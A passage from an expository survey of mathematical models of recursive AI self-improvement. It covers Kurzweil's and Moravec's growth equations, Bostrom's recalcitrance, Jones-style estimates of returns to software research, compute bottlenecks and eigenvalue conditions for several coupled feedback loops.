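Ord restates this in terms of machine generations. Suppose each generation designs the next, and the first takes two years to do so. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n^2 times as fast, the times are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. Speed can therefore grow without limit in a finite time even if the percentage improvement shrinks with each generation, provided nothing stops the design times from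 shrinking towards zero.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the weaker link, with speed proportional to knowledge. In Kurzweil (2001), *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, V stands for calculations per second per unit of cost, and W for knowledge about building computers:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give exponential growth at a constant rate, but Kurzweil's data showed a rising one. By his account, computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and almost every year in the 1990s. He therefore added the money spent on computation, N, which also grows exponentially:

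N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now proportional to N, so that rate also rises exponentially. The result is double-exponential growth, which is faster than any exponential but stays finite at any finite time. The 2001 essay names this growth correctly, but the solution it prints is wrong because it grows only as e^(Ct^2), with a growth rate that rises linearly. Sandberg's survey repeats the error. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, has a true double exponential.

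Kurzweil fitted such a curve to the calculations per second that a thousand dollars had bought since 1900. He used it to predict that a thousand dollars would buy the capacity of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains in about 2049. He argued that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's capacity would shift these dates by only a few years. This is true if growth follows his curve, since the first date would move by less than nine years if the brain needed a thousand times as much computation. But the dates could shift further if the curve itself changed. They also apply only to hardware, which Kurzweil called necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability.

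Sandberg questioned why spending should depend only on time. Knowledge presumably makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computers, so N should depend on W. He wrote that any positive feedback of this kind would give the model a singularity. For example, suppose knowledge initially grows at 10 per cent a year. If spending grows at 5 per cent a year regardless of knowledge, knowledge reaches 3.7 times its starting level after ten years and 31 times after twenty. If spending is instead proportional to knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite after ten years. If spending is proportional to the square root of knowledge, knowledge becomes infinite after twenty years.

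Not quite every positive feedback produces a singularity. Spending that rises as any fixed power of knowledge, however small, is enough to produce one, but spending that rises as the logarithm of knowledge is not. A discussion in 2003 centred on this exception.

### Is infinity credible?

The discussion was between Kurzweil, Moravec and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay had popularised the idea of a technological singularity. The essay restated Good's argument without equations. Sandberg notes that the argument fits both a finite-time singularity and merely accelerating growth, depending on the exact function.

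Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between the two. He modelled a single quantity x, starting at 1, and tried various equations in which its growth rate rises slightly faster than in proportion to x. The table includes some of these equations, with natural logarithms.

| Rate equation | Solution | x at t = 1 | Reaches infinity at |
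|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x | e^t | 2.72 | never |
| dx/dt = x^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))^10 | 2.87 | t = 10 |
| dx/dt = x(1 + log x) | e^(e^t − 1) | 5.57 | never |
| dx/dt = x(1 + (log x)^2) | e^(tan t) | 4.75 | t = 1.57 |
| dx/dt = x^2 | 1/(1 − t) | infinite | t = 1 |

The equations in the third and fourth rows differ only in that the fourth squares the logarithm. At t = 1, x is larger in the third, and it stays larger until it has grown almost eightfold. When x becomes infinite in the fourth, it has reached only 45 in the third. Someone who measured x through the first few doublings would probably conclude that the third was the one heading for infinity.

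Whether a row reaches infinity is a poor guide to how fast it grows in practice. Only the second row does, but at t = 5, halfway to its singularity, it has reached 1,024, while the third has passed 10^64. Machines would therefore far surpass people much sooner in the third row than in the second.

Kurzweil favoured growth like that in the third row. He found it hard to justify raising knowledge to a power above 1, but thought an analogy with networks could justify a logarithm. If the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user, but not twice as valuable. He took the value to each user to be proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, so the total value is proportional to n log n. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had estimated the total value as proportional to n^2, which Kurzweil thought too high. The 2005 appendix applies the same reasoning to knowledge,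 with dW/dt = W + W ln W.

Ord arrived at a close relative of this equation independently and found out later that Kurzweil had been there first. In

dA/dt = A log(A), with the solution A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

A can stand for the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. If A starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. If it starts at 1, it stays there, because log 1 is zero. The choice of unit for A therefore affects the prediction, unlike in the power law, where a change of unit can be offset by adjusting k. Ord considers the equation plausible but fragile, because researchers getting in each other's way could easily cancel the small logarithmic gain.

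Kurzweil had two more reasons for not predicting infinite growth. One was that a finite world seems unable to provide infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to expect the growth to end, but a weak one for choosing between equations. Sandberg makes the same criticism of economists, who he thinks often choose their equations to avoid explosive growth. He quotes a 2007 paper that requires knowledge never to become infinite at a finite date in the future and never to have been zero at a finite date in the past. In the power-law equation, exponents above 1 fail the first requirement and exponents below 1 fail the second, which leaves only exponential growth. But a model can be useful for fifty years without holding for all time, and if it doesn't have to hold for all time, the argument no longer rules out the other exponents.

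Kurzweil's other reason was that the data matched a double exponential, in which the doubling time shrinks by the same proportion in each period and never reaches zero. But his own rounded doubling times of three years, two years and one year, about half a century apart, fall in a straight line that reaches zero around 2050, which would mean hyperbolic growth with a singularity. Three rounded numbers can't settle which curve is right, but they show that the historical record fits the kind Kurzweil ruled out about as well as the kind he chose.

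### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* dropped computer speed and knowledge and wrote an equation for intelligence itself. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power, O, is the amount of work that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance, R, is the work needed for each further unit of intelligence. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, writes it as follows, with a constant here called k:

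dI/dt = kO/R(I)

On its own this is hardly a claim about the world, because it follows from the definition of recalcitrance. To get a prediction, Bostrom needs two further assumptions. Intelligence has to be a kind of optimisation power, so that one can measure both in the same units, and the system has to end up doing so much of the work that the human team no longer matters. Then O is simply I, and

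dI/dt = kI/R(I)

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much work for the next unit, then dI/dt = kI^2 and there is a singularity. Hoffman adds the opposite case, in which more intelligent systems are harder to improve. If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and intelligence grows linearly, even though the system puts all of its growing intelligence into improving itself. In general, if R is I^m, growth follows the power law with a growth exponent of 1 − m.

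It is worth putting the human team back in, because most of the interesting period comes before the system outgrows it. Let the team contribute a constant amount of work, 1, and let recalcitrance fall as 1/I:

dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

Computer speed obeys this equation in Moravec's mixture of people and machines. While the system is far below the team's level, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals, say every eighteen months. Once the system contributes as much as the team, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after eighteen, as in Bostrom's worked example. If recalcitrance instead stays constant from that point on, intelligence initially grows at the same speed but only triples in eighteen months.

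The outcome therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes with intelligence. Bostrom suggested Moore's law as an example of falling recalcitrance, but he acknowledged that chipmakers had also been putting in more resources. Hoffman adds that in many industries, costs fall as total production accumulates, and production has to double more than once for costs to halve. Moore's law may then show that effort has grown, rather than that each improvement has become easier. Computing has also benefited from progress in other industries, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

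Hoffman also objects to the idea of an AI that improves itself in isolation, which people have used to argue that one project would leave all its rivals behind. That conclusion follows only if working on itself is the fastest way for an AI to improve. An AI might improve faster by earning money and buying hardware, just as people trade instead of making everything themselves.

In his extended model, an AI has software S, which it must write itself, and hardware H, which it can buy. It spends a share s of its work on software and the rest on earning money:

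dS/dt = bIs and dH/dt = cI(1 − s)

Intelligence depends on S^α H^β, where S is software, H is hardware, and α and β measure how much each contributes. Hoffman finds that the best share of the AI's time to spend improving its software is α/(α + β), whatever the price of hardware. If both inputs matter equally, the AI should spend the other half of its time working for others to pay for hardware. The split stays the same if hardware steadily gets cheaper, or if the AI's work becomes more valuable as the economy grows.

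Trade ties the AI to the rest of the economy, but this doesn't necessarily slow it down. If intelligence equals S^α H^β, it grows exponentially when α + β is 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when the sum is above 1. If hardware also gets cheaper over time regardless of the AI's progress, the exponential case becomes a double exponential, for the same reason as in Kurzweil's model. But the exponents alone don't determine the growth. In Hoffman's first example, intelligence is the logarithm of S × H, and α and β are both 1. The half-and-half split still holds, but intelligence rises more and more slowly.

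Trade can help prevent a single winner if projects share or license their algorithms, because a newcomer can then buy a leading AI ready-made. If projects keep their algorithms secret and most of the effort goes into software, the leader's advantage compounds much as it would without trade.

### Intelligence as the speed of learning

One can also define intelligence as the rate at which a system gains knowledge, and let knowledge determine intelligence in turn. If K is knowledge and I is intelligence, a simple version is

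dK/dt = I and I = K^q

This model is mathematically the same as Moravec's, with intelligence in place of computer speed. The exponent q measures how much knowledge helps a system learn. It has the same role as the growth exponent p, so there is a singularity only if q is above 1.

If q is exactly one half and K starts at 1, then after twenty units of time intelligence has risen linearly to 11, while knowledge has risen to 121 and is accelerating. If q is below one half, intelligence grows ever more slowly, but knowledge still accelerates. Someone who cares about what the system can do might reasonably follow K instead of I, and would then report acceleration where someone following I would report a slowdown. They would still agree on whether and when a singularity occurs, because if either K or I becomes infinite, the other does at the same time.

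### Where the functions came from

None of these models was based on measurements of the feedback it described. Solomonoff took his constant from the falling price of computers that people had designed, and assumed that twice as many researchers would make the price fall twice as fast. Kurzweil fitted his curve to data from a century of hardware, also designed by people. Moravec rescaled his equations to remove the constants, because he only wanted to know which equations reach infinity. Hoffman used examples of recalcitrance whose consequences he could work out on paper.

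The choice of function is also easy to dispute. Sandberg mentions Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only as the logarithm of total investment in research. In Moravec's model of computers that do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to total computation. If it grows logarithmically instead, and we keep his optimistic assumption that V = e^W, the singularity disappears and computer speed grows exponentially. Rescher's law is no less reasonable a starting point than Moravec's proportional growth, though it may be wrong for computer science or may leave out many smaller findings that together matter more.

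Sandberg also reports a more basic criticism by Hamacher, who thought that the models of Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were too coarse because they left out competition, coordination and resource allocation. He replaced them with a market in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turns. Prices settle down for some supply and demand curves and become chaotic for others. When they are chaotic, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially and makes later prices unpredictable. Hamacher's market isn't a model of self-improvement, but forecasts of its prices can fail even when the modeller knows the equations exactly.

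Sandberg finds it unsurprising that equations easily produce explosive growth, since almost any increasing returns will do it. It is harder to tell whether a model closely tied to reality would do the same. In 1985 there was little evidence on which to base such a model. Solomonoff wrote that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods, and that Lenat had not yet got EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself.

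## One research loop: AI labour against diminishing returns

Since 2023, most people who model AI research have started from an equation that economists already used for human research. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. It allows for two effects that the early computer science models mostly left out: researchers duplicate each other's work, and the easy ideas run out. For AI software it reads

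dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

Here the capability variable A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software does per unit of computing power, or compute. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research divides among many people. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as efficiency rises.

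With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers overnight makes efficiency improve only 52 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If the number of researchers stays the same and efficiency doubles, its percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent. A fixed team would keep making progress, but each doubling of efficiency would take 41 per cent longer than the one before.

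Jones's explanation of why technology had improved exponentially therefore required a growing workforce. In his account, better technology let the population grow, and a larger population included more researchers. AI could make this loop much shorter.

### From human labour to AI labour

Suppose that AI can do research as well as people can. The supply of AI researchers is then the compute available to run them, C, times the efficiency with which they use it:

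L = CA

If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the power-law rate equation again, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the example. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies efficiency's growth rate by 1.52, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas multiplies it by 0.71, which leaves it 7 per cent higher than before. Growth therefore accelerates, but slowly, and efficiency has to double ten times, a thousandfold gain, before its doubling time halves.

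The exponent p exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β. Researchers usually express this using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to software research. Suppose research labour grows exponentially. Efficiency then settles into exponential growth too, and its growth rate stays constant only if A^β grows at the same rate as L^λ. So A grows as L^(λ/β), and each doubling of research input brings r doublings of efficiency. In the example r is 1.2, so doubling the input makes the software 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, which is more than the initial doubling.

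The two numbers are related by

p − 1 = β(r − 1)

so they pass 1 together, but r alone does not determine p. If r is 1.2 and β is 0.1, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 per cent less time than the last. If r is 1.2 and β is 0.8, it takes 10 per cent less. (Ord uses the letter r for the growth exponent, so his r would be 1.1 in the example where Eth and Davidson's is 1.2.)

If r is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising even with compute and human labour fixed. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the chips that AI companies could buy with their earnings, and its improvements take effect immediately, with no delay for training a new system.

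### Estimating r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method and compare it with more careful ones. In the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year and research input by 5.2 per cent, so r is about 0.27. If software were like the rest of the economy, AI researchers would run into diminishing returns very quickly.

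The method is exact only when both quantities grow exponentially at steady rates, but in that case the data can't separate λ from β. American research input and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of figures contain about as much information on the two exponents as three independent observations would. A long record of steady growth can therefore give a good estimate of r but almost no information about p, which sets how fast the growth rate changes.

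The best software data that Erdil and colleagues found come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into reductions in the computing time needed to play equally well. They measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day. The naive method gives an r of 2.4. The estimate falls to 0.83 in a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations and for a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could still be slightly above 1. The number of tests is also closer to a count of experiments than of researchers, so this r may not apply to AI labour.

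For each of four other fields, they had only one overall rate of progress, and they counted the people who had published papers on the subject. They combined this with a deliberately vague initial guess about λ and β that allowed r to be anywhere from 0.03 to 37. A single observation narrowed that range considerably, but the results still depended on the initial guess. The observations were also rough. For SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, they took a published remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware and combined it with the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

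Tadepalli compares several later estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He reports that Eth and Davidson got a range of 1 to 4 by dividing rates of progress in various fields by the growth of research input. He also includes two estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), along with his own.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
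|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Learning by trial and error | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
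| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1, so it leaves out the case in which the loop fizzles. Their method overstated r threefold for chess, although for computer vision Erdil and colleagues got nearly the same answer with either method. Tadepalli points out that earlier estimates of this kind measured the compute needed to train a model. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model after training. He therefore relied mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. That evidence covers few models and a short period, so he averaged it with three estimates based on training.

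All these estimates depend on what is counted as research input. A narrow count, such as the people working on the leading chess programs, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as everyone who works on game-playing software, and faster input growth gives a lower r. Most of the estimates also leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Causation can also run in reverse, since people move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to correct for this.

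Estimates of efficiency growth, the other half of the ratio, are no more certain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take both the efficiency of language models and the input to research on them to triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth. One, which covers every stage of building a model, is tenfold a year. Another, which covers only the first and largest stage of training, is 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If research input triples each year, these estimates give an r of 2.1, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively.

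The research input may also have changed since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because nobody outside the company knows what that compute costs relative to everything else. If this compute is already a substantial part of the research effort, r is below 1 unless efficiency has also started to improve faster.

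Forecasts based on r still need a value for it. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 1.25 as typical of the fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, and allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β.

AI researchers would speed up progress a great deal even if r were slightly below 1. If β is 0.5 and efficiency takes a year to double at first, a thousandfold gain takes 7.5 years when r is 1.2 and 14 years when r is 0.8. A human team of fixed size that started at the same pace would take 75 years. Most of the difference between 75 years and 7.5 therefore comes from having AI researchers at all, although much of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1.

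### When experiments run short

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If a lab added a million of them but no more chips, they might all end up waiting to run experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

To include it, replace labour in Jones's equation with research effort F, which combines labour L and experimental compute K:

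F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ measures how much compute matters at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so its limit, K^γ L^(1 − γ), replaces it there. The table shows research effort as labour increases, with compute fixed at 1 and γ at one half.

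| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

In the first column, effort never reaches 2, however many researchers there are. Effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, though the ceiling varies. Near the ceiling, AI labour no longer offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth slows. Acceleration could then continue only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. In that case a fixed team of humans could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

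If σ is above 1, compute does not change the condition that r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the labour exponent shrinks from λ to λ(1 − γ), so r(1 − γ) has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to a third. Of the central estimates in the earlier table, only the one for SAT solvers would then stay above 1. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p falls from 1.1 to 0.7.

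Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on staff numbers, wages, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute per employee rose about sixfold each time the price of compute relative to wages halved, which gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a compute bottleneck is not a serious obstacle.

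Over those years the companies were also training much larger models, so they may instead have needed more compute per researcher because useful experiments had become larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

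So the answer changes from one extreme to the other depending on what we assume researchers need. Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the first version. But if that version were right, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and it changed it enormously. The first version's result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When they used another method, σ fell to 0.89, below the threshold.

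The second version has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures on experimental compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate with a very different ratio, in which about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio had stayed the same, but if it changed over the decade, the estimate of σ could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

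Better software might also relieve the bottleneck by reducing the compute that experiments need. If efficiency multiplies experimental compute just as it multiplies AI labour, the two inputs are AK and AC. Doubling both doubles F, whatever σ is. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, and p is 1 + λ − β again, as if there were no bottleneck. This assumption holds if an experiment means training a model to a given level of ability, because better algorithms let a lab do that with less compute. It fails if an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, because the lab could then learn more from each experiment but couldn't run more of them. AI researchers might still overcome this limit if they were better than people at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones.

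Even if compute is a bottleneck, a large speed-up might still be possible. With σ at 0.89 and compute at two thirds of research spending, unlimited labour could raise research effort almost thirtyfold, and with λ at 0.6 efficiency would initially improve seven or eight times as fast. With σ at 0.5, unlimited labour could raise effort by at most 50 per cent. Whether σ is below 1 determines whether acceleration can continue indefinitely, but forecasting the next few years requires its actual value.

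The chips used to train the final model could also run short. The estimates of 2.5-fold yearly progress for large models and 1.5-fold for small ones suggest that many algorithmic improvements help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. If T stops growing, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. An r estimated while training runs were growing would be too high after that growth stopped. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected more compute, and might have found others if they had not.

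Past purchases probably can't settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly give some research teams more staff and others more compute, and measure how much each team speeds up. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More labour or more intelligence

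When A goes up in this model, a company can run more AI researchers, or the same number faster, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that an intelligence explosion still needs its own model. He regards the labour model as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more.

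Whitfill and Wu get from labour to intelligence by also assuming that an AI's intelligence rises without limit as the product of its training compute and software efficiency rises. Under this assumption, an explosion in efficiency also produces an explosion in intelligence. Whether the assumption holds depends on how models respond to training, which r does not measure.

Tadepalli objects to counting researchers in this way at all. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same objection applies to copies of a weak AI.

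He instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do some share α and people have to do the rest. However many AI researchers there are, total research effort can't exceed

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is now human labour alone and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. He uses a σ of 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research effort at most sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent of them, the limit is about 370-fold. A rise in efficiency brings research closer to this limit, but only a rise in α moves the limit itself.

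This also qualifies Ord's lower bound, which holds only once AI can do all of the research. Until then, an r above 1 is not enough, because the share of tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough. A growing share is not enough by itself either, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is more likely than capability to hold the loop back. If he is right, r is still the first number to measure, even though it does not show how fast AI's share of tasks is growing.

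## Several loops joined together

A company that finds a better way to train AI gets a more capable model, which helps its researchers find the next improvement. The model also earns revenue that pays for chips, and its use produces data for training its successor. Jones's equation models one of these loops and holds everything else constant. Cunningham and colleagues combine several loops using a rule that needs only multiplication and addition, as long as only one quantity builds up over time.

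### Multiply along a loop, then add the loops

In the basic model, the quantity that builds up is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a company needs half as much compute to train an AI system to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, A rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, meaning that matching the language model GPT-2 took 1/700 as much compute in 2026 as in 2019.

Efficiency affects the speed of research, dA/dt, through two loops. One is direct, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Let a be the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1 per cent and capability stays the same. The other loop runs through capability. Let b be the percentage by which capability rises when A rises by 1 per cent, and c the percentage by which dA/dt rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then becomes a b per cent gain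 in capability, which speeds up research by bc per cent. Both loops operate at once, so their effects add up, and growth accelerates if

a + bc > 1

In that case dA/dt has risen by a larger percentage than A, so A's percentage growth rate has gone up.

The labour model from the previous section is a special case. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a is 0.5 and bc is 0.6, so a + bc is 1.1, the growth exponent p we found earlier. Dividing bc by 1 − a gives 1.2, which is r.

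This rule requires knowing only how strongly each quantity responds to the others at present, not the full equation for how people, AI and compute combine in research. But these responses can change. A total above 1 may fall below it when research runs short of compute or data, so the acceleration may be temporary. The abilities that help with AI research may also improve faster than those that matter elsewhere.

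### When two quantities build up

Simple addition no longer works when two quantities accumulate. Suppose A is the efficiency with which a company trains models, and B is the efficiency with which it runs them. Improvements in either help with research on both. With some invented exponents,

dA/dt = A^0.5 B^0.6 and dB/dt = A^0.4 B^0.5

Time is in years, and both quantities start at 1. If B stays at 1, A takes 61 years to grow a thousandfold, and its growth keeps slowing. If both can change, the same gain takes 6.5 years.

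By the simple rule, A's direct loop has a strength of 0.5 and the loop through B has a strength of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, for a total of 0.74. This is too low because B also feeds back on itself, with a strength of 0.5. A gain in A speeds up research on B, and the resulting gain in B speeds up that research further. Once B has caught up, each 1 per cent rise in A has raised B by 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8 per cent. The loop through B therefore has a strength of 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and the total is 0.98.

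If the 0.4 is instead 0.5, each 1 per cent rise in A eventually brings a 1 per cent rise in B, and the total becomes 1.1. The joined system then accelerates, even though no exponent in either equation is above 0.6.

This bookkeeping gets complicated with more quantities. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give a general condition for a network of research fields that help one another. It uses a matrix, a table of numbers that shows how strongly each quantity affects the growth of every other. For the original pair of equations, it is

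| | 1% more A | 1% more B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage change in dA/dt | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Percentage change in dB/dt | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Suppose A is growing at 10 per cent a year and B at 8.16 per cent. The top row gives the growth rate of dA/dt, which is 0.5 × 10 + 0.6 × 8.16, or 9.90 per cent. The bottom row gives 8.08 per cent for dB/dt. These are 0.99 times the growth rates of A and B. When a matrix multiplies every number in a set by the same factor, that factor is called an eigenvalue. Here it is slightly below 1, so dA/dt and dB/dt grow by a slightly smaller percentage than A and B, and the percentage growth rates of A and B fall.

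The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the one that matters for joint growth. The other eigenvalue, 0.01, belongs to a combination in which one quantity grows while the other shrinks. Increasing the 0.4 to 0.5 makes the largest eigenvalue 1.05. In the software and hardware example from the first section, every entry in the matrix is 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2.

| Exponent of A in the second equation | Largest eigenvalue | First thousandfold gain in A | Next thousandfold gain | Singularity |
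|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 6.5 years | 6.8 years | never |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 5.7 years | 4.1 years | after 21 years |

Crossing the threshold therefore changes the time to the first thousandfold gain by less than a year. The crossing is also hard to detect. Even with an eigenvalue of 0.99, A's growth rate rises from 100 to 108 per cent a year over the first 2.4 years, because B starts out too large relative to A for that ratio to last. By the time the growth rate starts to fall, A has grown thirteenfold. Someone watching only A could reasonably report an acceleration, but it would not be self-sustaining.

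Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automates software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, so it is little help in estimating how strong the loops are while people still do much of the work.

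Some evidence is available on one link in the two-variable example, the benefit that cheaper-to-run AI brings to research on training. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. From interviews, METR estimated that human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and the humans' returns fell much less as spending rose. If running more agents soon stops helping, the exponent of 0.6 in the example would fall, and if it fell to zero, the largest eigenvalue would be only 0.5. But the agents' results came from a single run on one narrow problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole.

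### Revenue, chips and data

The same mathematics applies when AI companies use their earnings to buy chips. A more capable model brings in more money, which pays for more training compute, which makes the next model more capable, even if algorithms don't improve.

To include it, let y be the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. Output can mean the revenue of one company or the income of a whole economy. Let h be the percentage by which capability rises with 1 per cent more training compute and data, and m the percentage by which research speeds up with 1 per cent more compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. If the stocks of compute and data grow by amounts proportional to output, the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive from the eigenvalue is

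bc/(1 − a) + yh + bym/(1 − a) > 1

The first term is the research loop, the term yh is the loop through training compute and data, and the last term is for the additional research compute that output buys. The formula assumes that a and yh are each below 1, since either could otherwise accelerate growth by itself. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 1 and c is 0.4. The research loop then has a strength of 0.8 and would fizzle by itself. If y is 0.3, h is 0.5 and m is 0.2, the other two terms add 0.15 and 0.12. The total is 1.07, so growth accelerates.

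The condition is simpler for an economy that can use its output to build up every input it needs. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a 2023 review of the arguments for such growth, shows that growth is hyperbolic if production has increasing returns to these inputs. The review also considers an economy that can no longer accumulate one of its inputs, which may be enough to end the explosive growth. AI could have the opposite effect, because a company can buy more chips to run artificial researchers but can't manufacture more human ones.

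*CS 2881r week 6 recursive self improvement*, a set of course notes, has an even smaller model, with intelligence I and compute H:

dI/dt ∝ I^α H^(1 − α) and dH/dt ∝ I^c

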